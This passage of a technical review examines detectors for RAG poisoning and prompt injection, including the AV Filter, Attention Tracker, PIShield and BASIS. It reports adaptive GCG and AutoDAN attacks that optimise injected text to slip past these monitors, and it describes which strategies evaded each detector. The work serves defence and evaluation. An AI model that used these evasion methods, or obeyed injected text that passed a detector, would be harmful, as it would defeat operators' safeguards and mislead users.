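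*Cordon-MAS* (2026), which proposes a different defence for RAG, lists the AV Filter among methods that try to remove poisoned text before it influences the answer. It calls the assumption behind these methods fragile against attackers who optimise their text to evade detection. The paper makes this judgement in its review of related work and does not add a measurement of the AV Filter to the twelve results.

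A study of other filters shows why independent tests are needed. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) re-implemented RAGuard, a filter that examines the content of retrieved documents, and tested it on PoisonedRAG passages. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of every passage. Deleting only the question raised the share of poisoned passages that RAGuard missed from 19% to 76%. Its AUC fell less, from 0.953 to 0.758, because RAGuard still usually scored a poisoned passage as more suspicious than a clean one, even though most poisoned passages now fell on the wrong side of its threshold.

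The AV Filter doesn't look for a copied question, so it doesn't necessarily share this weakness. But it also relies on a fixed threshold, and an attacker who slightly lowers a passage's attention may get it below that threshold even if it still stands out most among the ten. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* also found that 12 of the 21 published defence evaluations it surveyed gave no false positive rate for the threshold they used. Choudhary and colleagues do give one for the AV Filter, so its false positives are easier to assess than those of many alternatives.

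### Conditions not tested

The adaptive tests leave out many of the conditions that an attacker or operator might meet:

| Condition | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Filter setting | α = ∞, known to the attacker | α = 5, α = 10 or a value unknown to the attacker |
| Model | Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, each attacked with full access | Transfer to another model; Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o or recent frontier models |
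| Query and benign passages | The same ones used in the search | Reworded queries or updated search results |
| Other defences | None | A perplexity filter or the keyword form of Certified Robust RAG |
| Retrieval | Passage inserted by hand | Whether the retriever would select the optimised passage |

Retrieval could be a serious obstacle for text optimized with GCG, because a token that lowers attention may also make the passage less similar to the query. Some editing is evidently tolerable, since in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, 93% of PoisonedRAG's passages were still retrieved for their target questions after the researchers deleted the copied question. But that edit left fluent prose about the same subject, and GCG may not do so.

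An attacker who also faced a perplexity filter could use AutoDAN, whose passages should be more fluent than GCG's, perhaps with little loss in success rate, since the two methods had similar rates. The AV Filter combined with the keyword form looks harder to defeat, because a low share of attention doesn't help the attacker once the model reads each passage separately.

For recent frontier models, it is unclear even how much computing an attack would take. Optimising a passage against an open model with 70 billion parameters would take roughly ten times as much computing per step as against one with seven billion. But if the operator of a closed model takes the attention weights from a substitute as small as Mistral-7B, the attacker can calculate the attention term with as little computing as in the original tests, regardless of the size of the model that writes the answer.

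## Adaptive tests of detectors for injected instructions

Choudhary and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only against the AV Filter. Researchers have also run such attacks, with conflicting results, against three detectors that use internal signals to find prompt injections: Attention Tracker, PIShield and BASIS. Optimised injections got past Attention Tracker in 66% to 100% of cases and past PIShield in at most 2%, and they succeeded against BASIS in at most 24%. Different people ran these tests, using different models, tasks and thresholds, so differences between the detectors may not fully explain the results.

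### What Attention Tracker measures

These detectors are for applications that give a model an instruction, such as "summarise these reviews", followed by data from an untrusted source. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examined attention from the last input token to everything before it, because the model computes the start of its response from that token. In some heads, most of this attention goes to the user's instruction when the data are clean, but shifts to the planted instruction when there is one. The shift was larger for attacks that succeeded more often.

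Only a few heads show the shift clearly. To find them, Hung and colleagues took 30 random sentences, added a simple planted instruction to a copy of each, and measured how much attention every head paid to the user's instruction. They kept a head if

mean(clean) − 4 × SD(clean) > mean(injected) + 4 × SD(injected),

where SD is the standard deviation. For example, a head with a mean of 0.60 and an SD of 0.03 on clean text, and a mean of 0.20 and an SD of 0.04 on injected text, passes because 0.48 is greater than 0.36. In Llama 3, the rule kept about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three out of 1,024. With these heads, the AUC on a public set of injections was 0.99, compared with 0.82 when the detector used every head.

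The focus score is the average attention to the user's instruction across the selected heads. Attention Tracker flags an input if this score falls below a threshold. It adds almost no computation because the model calculates the attention weights anyway. The AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two datasets and five open models. Hung and colleagues did not report error rates at a particular threshold or run an adaptive attack.

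NPAS also uses attention, but an attacker has to keep a different quantity normal:

| | NPAS | Focus score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention comes from | Every token of the response | The last input token |
| Attention goes to | Each retrieved passage | The user's instruction |
| Heads | All, averaged | A few, selected in advance |
| Sign of an attack | One passage receives too much | The instruction receives too little |
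| What the attacker must keep normal | The division of attention among passages | The attention left on the instruction |

One can look normal while the other does not. Suppose that the instruction normally receives 0.60 of the attention and ten passages share the other 0.40. If a poisoned passage takes 0.30 of that 0.40, its share among the passages is 75%, but the focus score is still 0.60. If instead the instruction's share falls to 0.20 and each passage receives 0.08, the focus score has collapsed, but the variance of the passages' shares is zero. (These figures are invented and treat all heads alike.)

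### A perfect AUC with many misses

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured Attention Tracker's error rates on two benchmarks. OpenPromptInjection covers seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and plants an instruction for one task in the data for another. MMLU-PI uses multiple-choice exam questions. The injections came from a fixed attack that combines several handwritten tricks. Jia and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta that does not use the model's internal signals.

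| Detector | Benchmark | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| PromptGuard | OpenPromptInjection | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| PromptGuard | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

On MMLU-PI, Attention Tracker ranked the inputs almost perfectly but missed 69% of the injections. This is possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the error rates depend on the threshold. For example, if clean inputs have focus scores between 0.80 and 0.95 and injected inputs have scores between 0.40 and 0.70, every injected input scores below every clean one, so the AUC is 1. A threshold of 0.75 would make no errors. A threshold of 0.50 would also flag no clean inputs, but it would miss every injection that scores above 0.50.

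The attention signal therefore worked on MMLU-PI, but the threshold was too low. The AUC also limits how many injections a higher threshold could have missed. If the operator raises the threshold until it flags 5% of clean inputs, any injection that still passes has a higher focus score than every flagged clean input, so the detector has ranked it wrongly against at least 5% of the clean set. An AUC that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so at most 0.5% of all pairs of an injection and a clean input are in the wrong order. At most 10% of the injections can then pass, because 10% of 5% is 0.5%.

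An operator could find this threshold using only clean inputs, as long as those inputs resemble the ones the application will receive. An application that handles several kinds of data might need a separate threshold for each.

### Longer inputs and agents

Later tests suggest that one threshold is not enough. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a rival detector, tested Attention Tracker on a wider range of data. On four datasets of mostly short texts, it flagged no clean inputs but missed 53% to 100% of injections. On two datasets with documents of up to 10,000 words, it missed no injections but flagged 98% to 99% of the clean documents. No threshold gave low error rates on all four shorter datasets.

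Length is a likely cause of the false alarms, because a long document has many more tokens that can draw attention away from the instruction. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly, but that evidently does not hold for documents this long.

On OpenPromptInjection, Zou, Liu and colleagues report a false negative rate of 0.53, averaged over eight attacks. Jia and colleagues report 0.00 for a single attack, which earlier work had found to be the strongest handwritten one. Weaker attacks shift attention less, which could explain much of the difference.

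In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the planted instruction is inside the output of a tool, such as a bank's transaction records or messages from a workplace chat. Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier, AttnDA, on the same attention data. The AUCs, averaged over five models, were:

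| Source of heads or training data | Test data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic sentences | LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Synthetic sentences | InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic sentences | AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The heads that Attention Tracker selects from synthetic sentences performed poorly on AgentDojo, with an AUC of 0.57, close to chance. Selecting new heads from AgentDojo examples raised the AUC only to 0.62. Kawasaki and Lee do not report error rates at a threshold, but the clean and injected scores overlapped so much that no threshold could have separated them well. On MMLU-PI, by contrast, resetting the threshold would have solved most of the problem.

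AttnDA uses every head and gives each one a weight of roughly

*w* = (mean(injected) − mean(clean)) / (variance(injected) + variance(clean)),

where the means and variances are those of the head's own focus score. A head that separates the two classes well receives a large weight, which can be positive or negative. This matters because with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, injections in AgentDojo raised the focus score in 42% of heads. Attention Tracker discards those heads because it looks only for a fall.

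However, AttnDA worked well on AgentDojo only after training on AgentDojo. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other datasets, its AUC on AgentDojo was between 0.62 and 0.65. An operator would therefore need labelled attacks from a similar agent. The AgentDojo subset had only 51 samples across training and testing. The 95% interval for the AUC of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, which does not account for the uncertainty from training on so few examples.

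Kawasaki and Lee also found that Attention Tracker's public code differs from its published description. The code divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data, while the paper uses the attention on the instruction alone. For some models, the code also misplaced the boundary between instruction and data. Kawasaki and Lee corrected this error, but other tests that used the code may have the same error.

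### Evading Attention Tracker

In all of these tests, Attention Tracker missed injections that nobody had designed to evade it. Jia and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker had full access to both the model and the detector. The objective had two parts: to make the model give the right answer to the injected task, and to keep the focus score high enough to pass. (Their text describes the attacker as minimising the focus score, which would make detection easier, but their formula raises it.)

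They ran the search with GCG against Qwen2-1.5B, using 50 cases from OpenPromptInjection and 25 from MMLU-PI. In one version, the attacker could change only the text that leads into the planted instruction. In the others, the attacker could also change the instruction itself, or both the instruction and the data for the injected task. The false negative rates were:

| Text that the attacker could change | OpenPromptInjection | MMLU-PI |
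|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Lead-in and instruction | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Lead-in, instruction and injected data | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Every input that evaded Attention Tracker also made the model give the answer the attacker wanted. If the application blocks whatever the detector flags, the attack success rate therefore equals the false negative rate.

The results on OpenPromptInjection are more informative because the detector had caught every fixed injection there without flagging any clean inputs, so the optimisation clearly made a difference. On MMLU-PI, the detector already missed 69% of fixed injections. If the 25 cases were typical, the attacker had to hide only about eight that the detector would otherwise have caught. Jia and colleagues do not give an AUC for the optimised inputs, so it is unclear whether a stricter threshold would have caught them.

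They suggest that changing the instruction helped because the search replaced some of its words, so the data no longer seemed to contain a clear instruction. The type of task may also have helped, because many of the answers are a single word or letter, and a token search may be able to push a small model toward such an answer without an instruction. That would probably be harder if the attacker wanted a long response or a series of actions.

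Attention Tracker also ignores most of the model's heads. An attacker has to keep attention normal in the selected heads but can let it shift in the others, and that shift may be enough to change the response.

### PIShield and the missing control

PIShield uses activations rather than attention. Activations are the numbers a model uses to represent each token, and every layer updates them. PIShield takes the last token's activations after layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B and passes them to a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text contains an instruction. Zou, Liu and colleagues trained it on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with planted instructions.

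PIShield reads the data without the user's instruction, so it does not look for a change of task. It should therefore be able to detect an instruction to answer the user's own question wrongly, which might distract the model less from its original task. Against fixed attacks, it averaged a 0.5% false positive rate and a 1.4% false negative rate.

The adaptive attack assumed full access to the model that answers, the model that the detector reads and the classifier. It minimised

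loss = −log(1 − *p*) + λ × (loss for the attacker's target output),

where *p* is the classifier's probability that the text contains an injection. Zou, Liu and colleagues set λ to 1 and ran GCG for 100 steps on 100 injections from each of four benchmarks. The false negative rate was 2% on OpenPromptInjection and zero on the other three, or about two misses in 400.

They take this as a sign that the attacker's two aims may conflict, since wording that pushes the model toward the target output may also make the injection easier to detect. The test supports that idea only weakly, because they do not report how often the optimised injections worked on the model. The missing figure does not affect how well the defence did in this test, since the attack success rate cannot exceed 2% if the application blocks flagged inputs. But it is needed to judge the search. If few of the injections worked,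 the search failed at both aims, and its failure to evade PIShield is weak evidence that the aims conflict.

Removing the second term from the loss would have been a simple, useful control, because the attacker would then only have had to evade the classifier. Text that passes certainly exists, because PIShield passes nearly all ordinary text. If the search still couldn't find any, the problem would lie in the search rather than in a conflict between the two aims. If the search easily evaded the classifier without the second term but not with it, that would be much better evidence for a conflict.

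### Predicting whether an injection will work

BASIS (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tries to avoid blocking injections that would fail anyway. In one test, Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts with a plain instruction and no defence, and 322 of 500 fixed injections failed. Blocking those 322 inputs would have stopped the model from completing tasks it was going to do correctly.

Before the model starts to write, BASIS measures attention from the last input token. If a head's attention is *I* to the instruction and *D* to the data, its ratio is *I*/(*I* + *D*), which Attention Tracker's public code also computes. Two linear classifiers, known as probes, use the ratios from many heads. The existence probe estimates the probability that the data contain an injection, and the breach probe estimates the probability that the model will follow it. BASIS blocks an input only if both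 probabilities exceed their thresholds.

For Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically uses about 10 attention heads and the breach probe uses 100 to 300. Against fixed attacks, the existence probe had an AUC of 1.000 on all six models that Qin and colleagues tested. The breach probe, which predicts whether an attack will succeed, had a lower average AUC of 0.953.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker searched for injections that would succeed while lowering the score of one probe. Qin and colleagues used 50 injections for each combination of probe and search method, all against Qwen3-8B with one sentiment task and one version of the instruction:

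| Probe the attacker tried to evade | Search | ASR, no defence | ASR, BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (fixed attacks) | None | 10% | 0.6% |
| Breach | GCG | 90% | 24% |
| Breach | AutoDAN | 100% | 0% |
| Existence | GCG | 100% | 0% |
| Existence | AutoDAN | 98% | 0% |

The 24% is 12 successes in 50, with a 95% interval from 14% to 37%. It is a better guide to the risk than the 6% average of the four adaptive results, because an attacker could use whichever search works.

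The rule that reduces unnecessary blocking also helps the attacker, who has to evade only one of the probes. The breach probe was the weaker one. The existence probe flagged every successful injection that the attacker optimised against it, so using that probe alone might have been safer. But on its own it would block nearly every injection that the model would have resisted, while BASIS blocked only 9% of these in the fixed test. Qin and colleagues do not say whether the existence probe flagged the 12 injections that got through.

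### Explaining the conflicting results

GCG never evaded the existence probe but evaded Attention Tracker in at least two thirds of cases, even though the two detectors rely on similar information. The difference between attention and activations therefore does not fully explain the conflicting results.

| | Attention Tracker | PIShield | BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Attention to the instruction in a few heads | Activations of the last token | Instruction's share of attention in many heads |
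| Who ran the adaptive test | Outside researchers | Its designers | Its designers |
| Model that the detector reads | Qwen2-1.5B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Search | GCG | GCG, 100 steps | GCG and AutoDAN |
| Injections | 50 and 25 | 400 | 200 |
| Injections that passed and succeeded | 66–100% | At most 2% | 0–24% |

The attackers' knowledge probably does not explain the difference, since all three tests gave them access to both the model and the detector.

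Training a detector on many labelled injections might make it harder to evade, because its classifier can place the boundary closer to the clean inputs, leaving less room for an injection to pass as clean. Attention Tracker chooses its heads from only 30 sentences and their altered copies, and its threshold was badly placed on at least one of the two benchmarks. PIShield and BASIS fit their classifiers to much larger sets of labelled injections, though BASIS was tested on the same tasks it was trained on. Kawasaki and Lee's results are consistent with this explanation, but they used only fixed datasets, and AttnDA lost much of its advantage on unfamiliar data.

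Model size could also matter. Qwen2-1.5B is about a fifth the size of the other two models, and it may be easier to push toward a chosen answer with text that does not look like an instruction. No one ran the same adaptive attack on Attention Tracker with a larger model, so the effect of size is unknown.

Differences between the searches are harder to assess. Jia and colleagues gave the target-output term a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 in the PIShield test. These weights are not directly comparable because the evasion terms have different scales, but each study used only one weight, and it may have been a poor choice. Jia and colleagues also don't report the number of steps, so we can't tell whether their search ran for longer than the 100 steps used against PIShield.

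The results for PIShield and BASIS warrant caution because, as Tramèr and colleagues showed, designers' own adaptive attacks can be too weak. Jia and colleagues had the opposite incentive, since they set out to show that existing evaluations were too lenient. However, three of them also worked on PIShield, and both studies used GCG, so the attackers' skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the PIShield results and theirs.

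The data do not support a ranking of the three detectors, because no study ran the same attack on two of them with the same model and cases. The data also do not show whether activations are harder to disguise than attention. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on activations, and its AUC on AgentDojo fell from 0.91 to between 0.54 and 0.59 when the training data came from another dataset. But they used far fewer training examples than PIShield had, and they used the model's last layer, which Zou, Liu and colleagues had found to be worse than some earlier layers. Their result suggests that such classifiers may transfer poorly between datasets, but it does not test PIShield.

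These rates are also not comparable with the average of 22% for adaptive attacks on the AV Filter, because those attacks used false claims and had to overcome nine benign passages that often supported the correct answer. None of the adaptive tests of Attention Tracker, PIShield or BASIS included false claims. PIShield detects instructions in the data, and a false statement about the towers of the Sagrada Familia does not contain one. Such a statement also gives the model no competing task, so it may not draw attention away from the user's question. An attacker who wants a RAG system to give a wrong answer might therefore avoid all three detectors without any optimisation.

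## Whether an effective attack must leave a detectable trace

Each test so far sets one search against one detector, so a better search or a better detector could overturn the result. Deciding whether any attack could be both effective and undetectable requires a definition of "undetectable". Choudhary and colleagues define it through a game between an attacker and a defender, and argue that an attack which succeeds with only a few passages cannot be fully stealthy. Their argument is fairly strong for questions with one short answer and plenty of honest evidence, but weaker for many other requests to RAG systems.

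### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers often define secrecy by asking whether an opponent can tell two things apart. The Stealth Attack Distinguishability Game applies this idea to retrieved passages:

1. An arbiter chooses a query and a target answer, and retrieves a clean set of passages.
2. The attacker, who knows the RAG system and its database, writes the poisoned passages. The arbiter adds them to the database and retrieves again, which produces the corrupted set.
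3. The arbiter gives the defender the query and both sets, in random order.
4. The defender names the set that it takes to be corrupted.

The corruption fraction ε limits how many passages the attacker may add. The defender's advantage is the distance between its win rate and a coin toss:

advantage = |P(correct guess) − 1/2|.

A defender's advantage is 0 if it guesses at random and 0.5 if it is always right. The advantage is also 0.5 if the defender is always wrong, since reversing its guesses would make it always right. An attack is τ-stealthy if no efficient defender has an advantage above τ, and perfectly stealthy if τ = 0. A defender is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of its input.

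The definition covers every efficient defender, including those not yet invented. Showing that many detectors fail therefore can't prove a claim of stealth, though one good detector can refute it. An attack can also be stealthy in this sense without working, so the question is whether an attack can have a low τ and still produce the target answer.

Taken literally, the game has a loophole. In the standard system that Choudhary and colleagues describe, the retriever scores each passage independently and keeps the top ten. With one poisoned passage, the two sets share nine passages and differ in the tenth. The poisoned passage must have scored at least as high as the benign one it displaced, because the retriever selected it. The rules withhold only the database from the defender, so a defender that knows the retriever can score the two unshared passages and, except when they tie, win every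 time, regardless of the answer. The loophole doesn't affect the experiments, because Choudhary and colleagues inserted the passages by hand and their defender ignores retrieval scores. But someone would have to close it before any attack on a system of this kind could count as stealthy under the definition.

### How often the attention-based defender won

Their defender computes NPAS for both sets and names the one with the higher variance. It needs no threshold, unlike the AV Filter. Against fixed attacks, it won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28, so those attacks are not τ-stealthy for any τ below 0.28. Averaging the published win rates over four open models and three values of α shows where the defender did well:

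| Attack | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| False claim | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The win rate was below 0.5 in three of the 72 combinations behind these averages. It was 0.41 for false claims on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 (α = 5), 0.47 for false claims on multiple-choice RealtimeQA with DeepSeek-R1 (α = 5), and 0.48 for instructions on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B (α = ∞). The first two figures are based on only about ten successful attacks per run of 100 queries, so the defender may have done no worse than guessing.

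A poisoned passage can, however, lower the variance. Suppose one honest passage in the clean set receives 40% of the attention and the other nine receive 6.7% each, which gives a variance of 100. If a poisoned passage replaces one of the nine, it and the honest passage might each receive 27%, and the other eight 5.75% each. The variance then falls to 72, and the defender picks the wrong set. Attention is uneven more often in clean sets from Natural Questions than in those from the other datasets, which may be why the defender did worst there.

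The 0.78 covers only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system, whereas the game includes every attempt. If an attack succeeds on 30% of queries and the defender can only guess on the rest, the defender's overall win rate is 0.58 and its advantage is 0.08. Leaving out the failures is reasonable because an operator worries mainly about attacks that work, but the 0.28 is an advantage against successful attacks, not the advantage as defined.

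The defender also has a clean version of the same set, which no operator has. An operator sees a single set and must decide whether its variance is high for that query without knowing the variance of the clean version.

### Why passing the AV Filter does not establish stealth

The adaptive searches, which reached an ASR of up to 35%, stopped once the variance fell below 26.2. The defender in the game compares the variance with that of the clean set, which is usually much lower. Choudhary and colleagues' false positive rates at different thresholds show how low:

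| Model | Dataset | Clean sets with variance of 10 or less | Clean sets with variance of 26.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 91% |
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA | 62% | 76% |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 55% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 82% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA | 67% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 59% | 64% |

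If every optimised set ended with a variance just under the threshold of 26.2, all of them would pass the filter. The corrupted set would still have the higher variance in 64% to 91% of pairs, or 76% on average, so the defender would win about as often as it does against passages that nobody has tried to hide. The real win rate could be lower, since some searches may have ended well below the threshold. Choudhary and colleagues do not report a win rate for the adaptive attacks.

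An attacker who knows all the benign passages could instead calculate the variance of the clean set and aim for that. This would defeat this defender, but a stealthy attack must also withstand every other efficient defender.

### Whether a successful passage must have unusual influence

Since tests against particular detectors can't establish stealth, the case for or against it has to come from an argument. Choudhary and colleagues' reasoning involves three claims:

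1. A few passages that overturn what the majority supports must have unusual influence on the answer.
2. That influence must show in some signal.
3. A defender can find the signal at an acceptable cost.

They regard the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth as fundamental, but they leave the claim about cost open.

The claim about influence is hard to dispute if "influence" means the difference a passage makes to the answer. Suppose Llama 2 outputs "5" when given nine benign passages about the Sagrada Familia, and "3" once a poisoned passage is added. No rewording of the poisoned passage can avoid this influence, because changing the answer is the attacker's goal.

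Whether the poisoned passage's influence is unusual depends on the other passages. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the benign passages agree on the correct answer and outnumber the poisoned ones. If four benign passages support "5", removing any one of them should make no difference, so the poisoned passage stands out. But benign passages can disagree, for example if some of the retrieved pages date from a time when only three towers were complete. If the benign passages leave "5" at a probability of 0.48 and "3" at 0.44, a poisoned passage needs to shift the probabilities by only a few points to change the answer. Removing one of the outdated pages might then change it back, just as removing the poisoned passage would, so the poisoned passage would have no more influence than several benign ones.

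An attack may also take less influence when the model has no correct answer to overturn. Even without an attack, the models failed to answer about a third of RealtimeQA queries correctly. On those queries, an attacker has to replace only a wrong answer or an "I don't know" response.

### Whether the influence must show in attention

Choudhary and colleagues write that the ideal measure of a passage's influence would be the probability of the response given that the passage is in the set. They use attention as a proxy because the model already computes it. Since 2019, when Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not explanation, researchers have disputed how closely attention tracks influence.

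*Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) describes earlier experiments on simple recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. In those experiments, the words with high attention weights were not necessarily those that mattered most according to gradients, and very different sets of attention weights could lead to almost the same prediction. If the same held for a RAG system, a passage could in principle produce the target answer while receiving an ordinary share of attention.

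Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had varied each attention weight independently, detached from the parameters that compute it. The objection matters even more for an attacker, who can choose only the words of a poisoned passage, while the model's fixed parameters determine the attention weights. Jain and Wallace showed that low attention doesn't rule out influence, but they did not show that there is wording that would produce both.

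*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises another reply, that attention can be one valid explanation of a prediction without being the only one. This is a reasonable defence of using attention to understand a model, but it is less reassuring for someone running a filter. If several explanations are valid, an attacker can try to make the one the filter checks look benign.

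In a transformer, a token's influence can differ from its attention weight because the weight multiplies a vector that represents the token's content, and the token's contribution depends on both. For example, a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 8 contributes more (0.40) than a weight of 0.20 on a vector of length 1 (0.20).

A poisoned passage can also influence the response indirectly, through the query. The query comes after the passages in the model's input, so its tokens can take in information from a poisoned passage before the model writes anything. The response can then draw on that information by attending to the query. NPAS counts only direct attention from the response to the passages, so it would miss this influence. How much influence takes this route in practice has to be measured, but results on fixed attacks suggest that enough influence is direct for NPAS to be useful.

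Evidence from a different task shows that attention averaged over heads, as in NPAS, can be nearly identical whether a model follows an instruction or violates it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model went on to use it and 0.012 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly show how a model uses information.

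Other measures may track influence more closely. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith (2019) that removes words from a text and records how soon the classifier changes its decision. In that test, attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone. For RAG, *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for influential keywords that recur across the retrieved documents, then checks whether they affect the model's predictions. The paper reports strong detection on three question-answering benchmarks and six models. Measures like these may still detect a passage that an attacker has hidden from NPAS.

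It is therefore plausible that influence must show in some signal, but not that it must show in attention. When a passage has changed the answer, at least one signal is always available, because removing the passage changes the answer back.

### Finding influence by removing passages

An operator can test for influence directly by removing one passage at a time and having the model answer again. With ten passages, this takes ten extra runs. What follows is reasoning from Choudhary and colleagues' assumptions, since they did not run such a test. Suppose that the model gives the target answer whenever it sees a poisoned passage, and otherwise answers correctly if at least one passage supports the correct answer. The Sagrada Familia query could then turn out in five ways:

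| Relevant passages among the ten | Answer | Removal that changes it | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest, one poisoned | 3 | The poisoned passage | 5 |
| Four honest | 5 | None | – |
| One honest | 5 | The honest passage | "I don't know" |
| One poisoned | 3 | The poisoned passage | "I don't know" |
| One honest, one poisoned | 3 | The poisoned passage | 5 |

With four clean passages, the test always finds the poisoned passage when there is one and never raises a false alarm. Rewording the passage to draw less attention would not help the attacker, because the test measures only the passage's effect on the answer.

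With only one honest passage, the test gives a false alarm, because removing the only source of an answer also changes the answer. The operator could ignore removals that lead to "I don't know", but would then miss a poisoned passage when no honest passage answers the question. The more promising result in the last row depends on the model having followed the poisoned passage. A real model might follow the honest one instead. Removing it would then change the answer from 5 to 3, and the test would flag the honest passage. Choudhary and colleagues accept that no defence of this kind can resolve an even split between correct and false evidence without an outside source of truth.

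The AV Filter's false alarms roughly indicate how often evidence is this scarce. With Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, the filter removed a passage from about 24% of clean sets and accuracy fell by about five points, so the model lost a correct answer in roughly one removal out of five. If the loss came from the missing passages rather than the filter's reordering of the set, a removal test would falsely flag at least 5% of clean queries.

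### The cost of testing combinations

Removing single passages is not always enough. If two poisoned passages both state that 3 towers are complete, the answer stays at 3 when either one is gone. The operator has to remove both at once, and with ten passages there are 45 pairs to try. (If the attack needs both passages to work, removing either one is enough.) To cover every combination of up to four passages, the operator needs

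10 + 45 + 120 + 210 = 385 extra runs.

The number stays manageable for small sets and grows very quickly for large ones when the attacker controls a fixed fraction:

| Retrieved passages | Largest combination removed | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 |
| 10 | 4 | 385 |
| 20 | 2 | 210 |
| 20 | 8 | 263,949 |
| 50 | 20 | About 114 trillion |

Testing larger combinations also requires more passages that support the correct answer. If only four do and the operator tries removing every combination of four, one of those combinations removes all the support and raises a false alarm. Avoiding this requires more supporting passages than the operator removes at once, so the 385-run test needs at least five out of ten. Search results for a popular question might include that many, but results for an obscure one probably would not.

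If each response costs a tenth of a cent, ten extra runs cost one cent per query and 385 runs cost about 39 cents. A bank or a hospital might pay that for an important question, but a search engine could hardly afford it for every query. The operator has to pay for the test on every query, while the attacker pays for the search only once per passage. The runs are independent, so an operator with enough hardware can do them at the same time and avoid most of the delay.

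In the distinguishing game, the same idea takes only three runs. The defender runs the model on each of the two sets, one clean and one corrupted, and on the passages they share. If the shared passages lead to the answer 5, the set that leads to 3 is the corrupted one. This works for any number of poisoned passages as long as the shared passages still support the correct answer. Under that condition, no attack that changes the answer can be stealthy in the game, however little attention its passages receive. An operator has only one set, so they have to search for the right passages to remove.

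### A removal test in practice

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, built a defence that includes a removal test. (It appears to be unrelated to the content filter of the same name.) The system retrieves five passages and produces six answers, one from the full set and one with each passage missing. It gives passage *i* the score

*A*ᵢ = (1 − *s*ᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, Δ*H*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and Δ*H*ᵢ is the amount by which removing the passage reduces the model's uncertainty. The system drops the passage with the highest score and answers from the other four.

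When 5% to 30% of the examples in Natural Questions were poisoned, the ASR was zero in every configuration that used the removal test. This is encouraging, but the attacks were not especially strong. Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct passages to include errors, and at 10% poisoning, the ASR was only 7.2% when the sole defence was a retriever trained to rank such passages lower. They did not test PoisonedRAG or gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that their results may underestimate real attacks.

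The formula gives little protection to a correct passage that is important to the answer. Its uncertainty term is meant to distinguish such a passage from a poisoned one, since removing a poisoned passage should make the model more certain and removing a correct one should not. Suppose that only one passage supports the answer, and that the answer without it has a similarity of 0.3 to the original. That passage scores 0.7 even if removing it makes the model less certain, because the uncertainty term cannot go below zero. Removing any of the other four passages changes nothing, so they score zero and the system drops the only useful one.

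### When the argument does not apply

This reasoning assumes that poisoned passages are in the minority. If six poisoned passages out of ten say that 3 towers are complete and the other four say 5, removing any combination of up to four leaves at least two that say 3, and the answer may never change. A defence that relies on agreement would flag the honest passages as outliers. Choudhary and colleagues call this an information-theoretic limit, which more computing cannot overcome. It applies to defences that judge passages only by comparing them with one another. An operator could also use other information, such as the fact that the six passages that say 3 all come from websites registered last week.

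Scarce evidence makes clean passages look poisoned, especially when a question needs several passages to answer. In the earlier example of the film director's birthplace, removing either of the two passages changes the answer, so both look as suspicious as a poisoned one.

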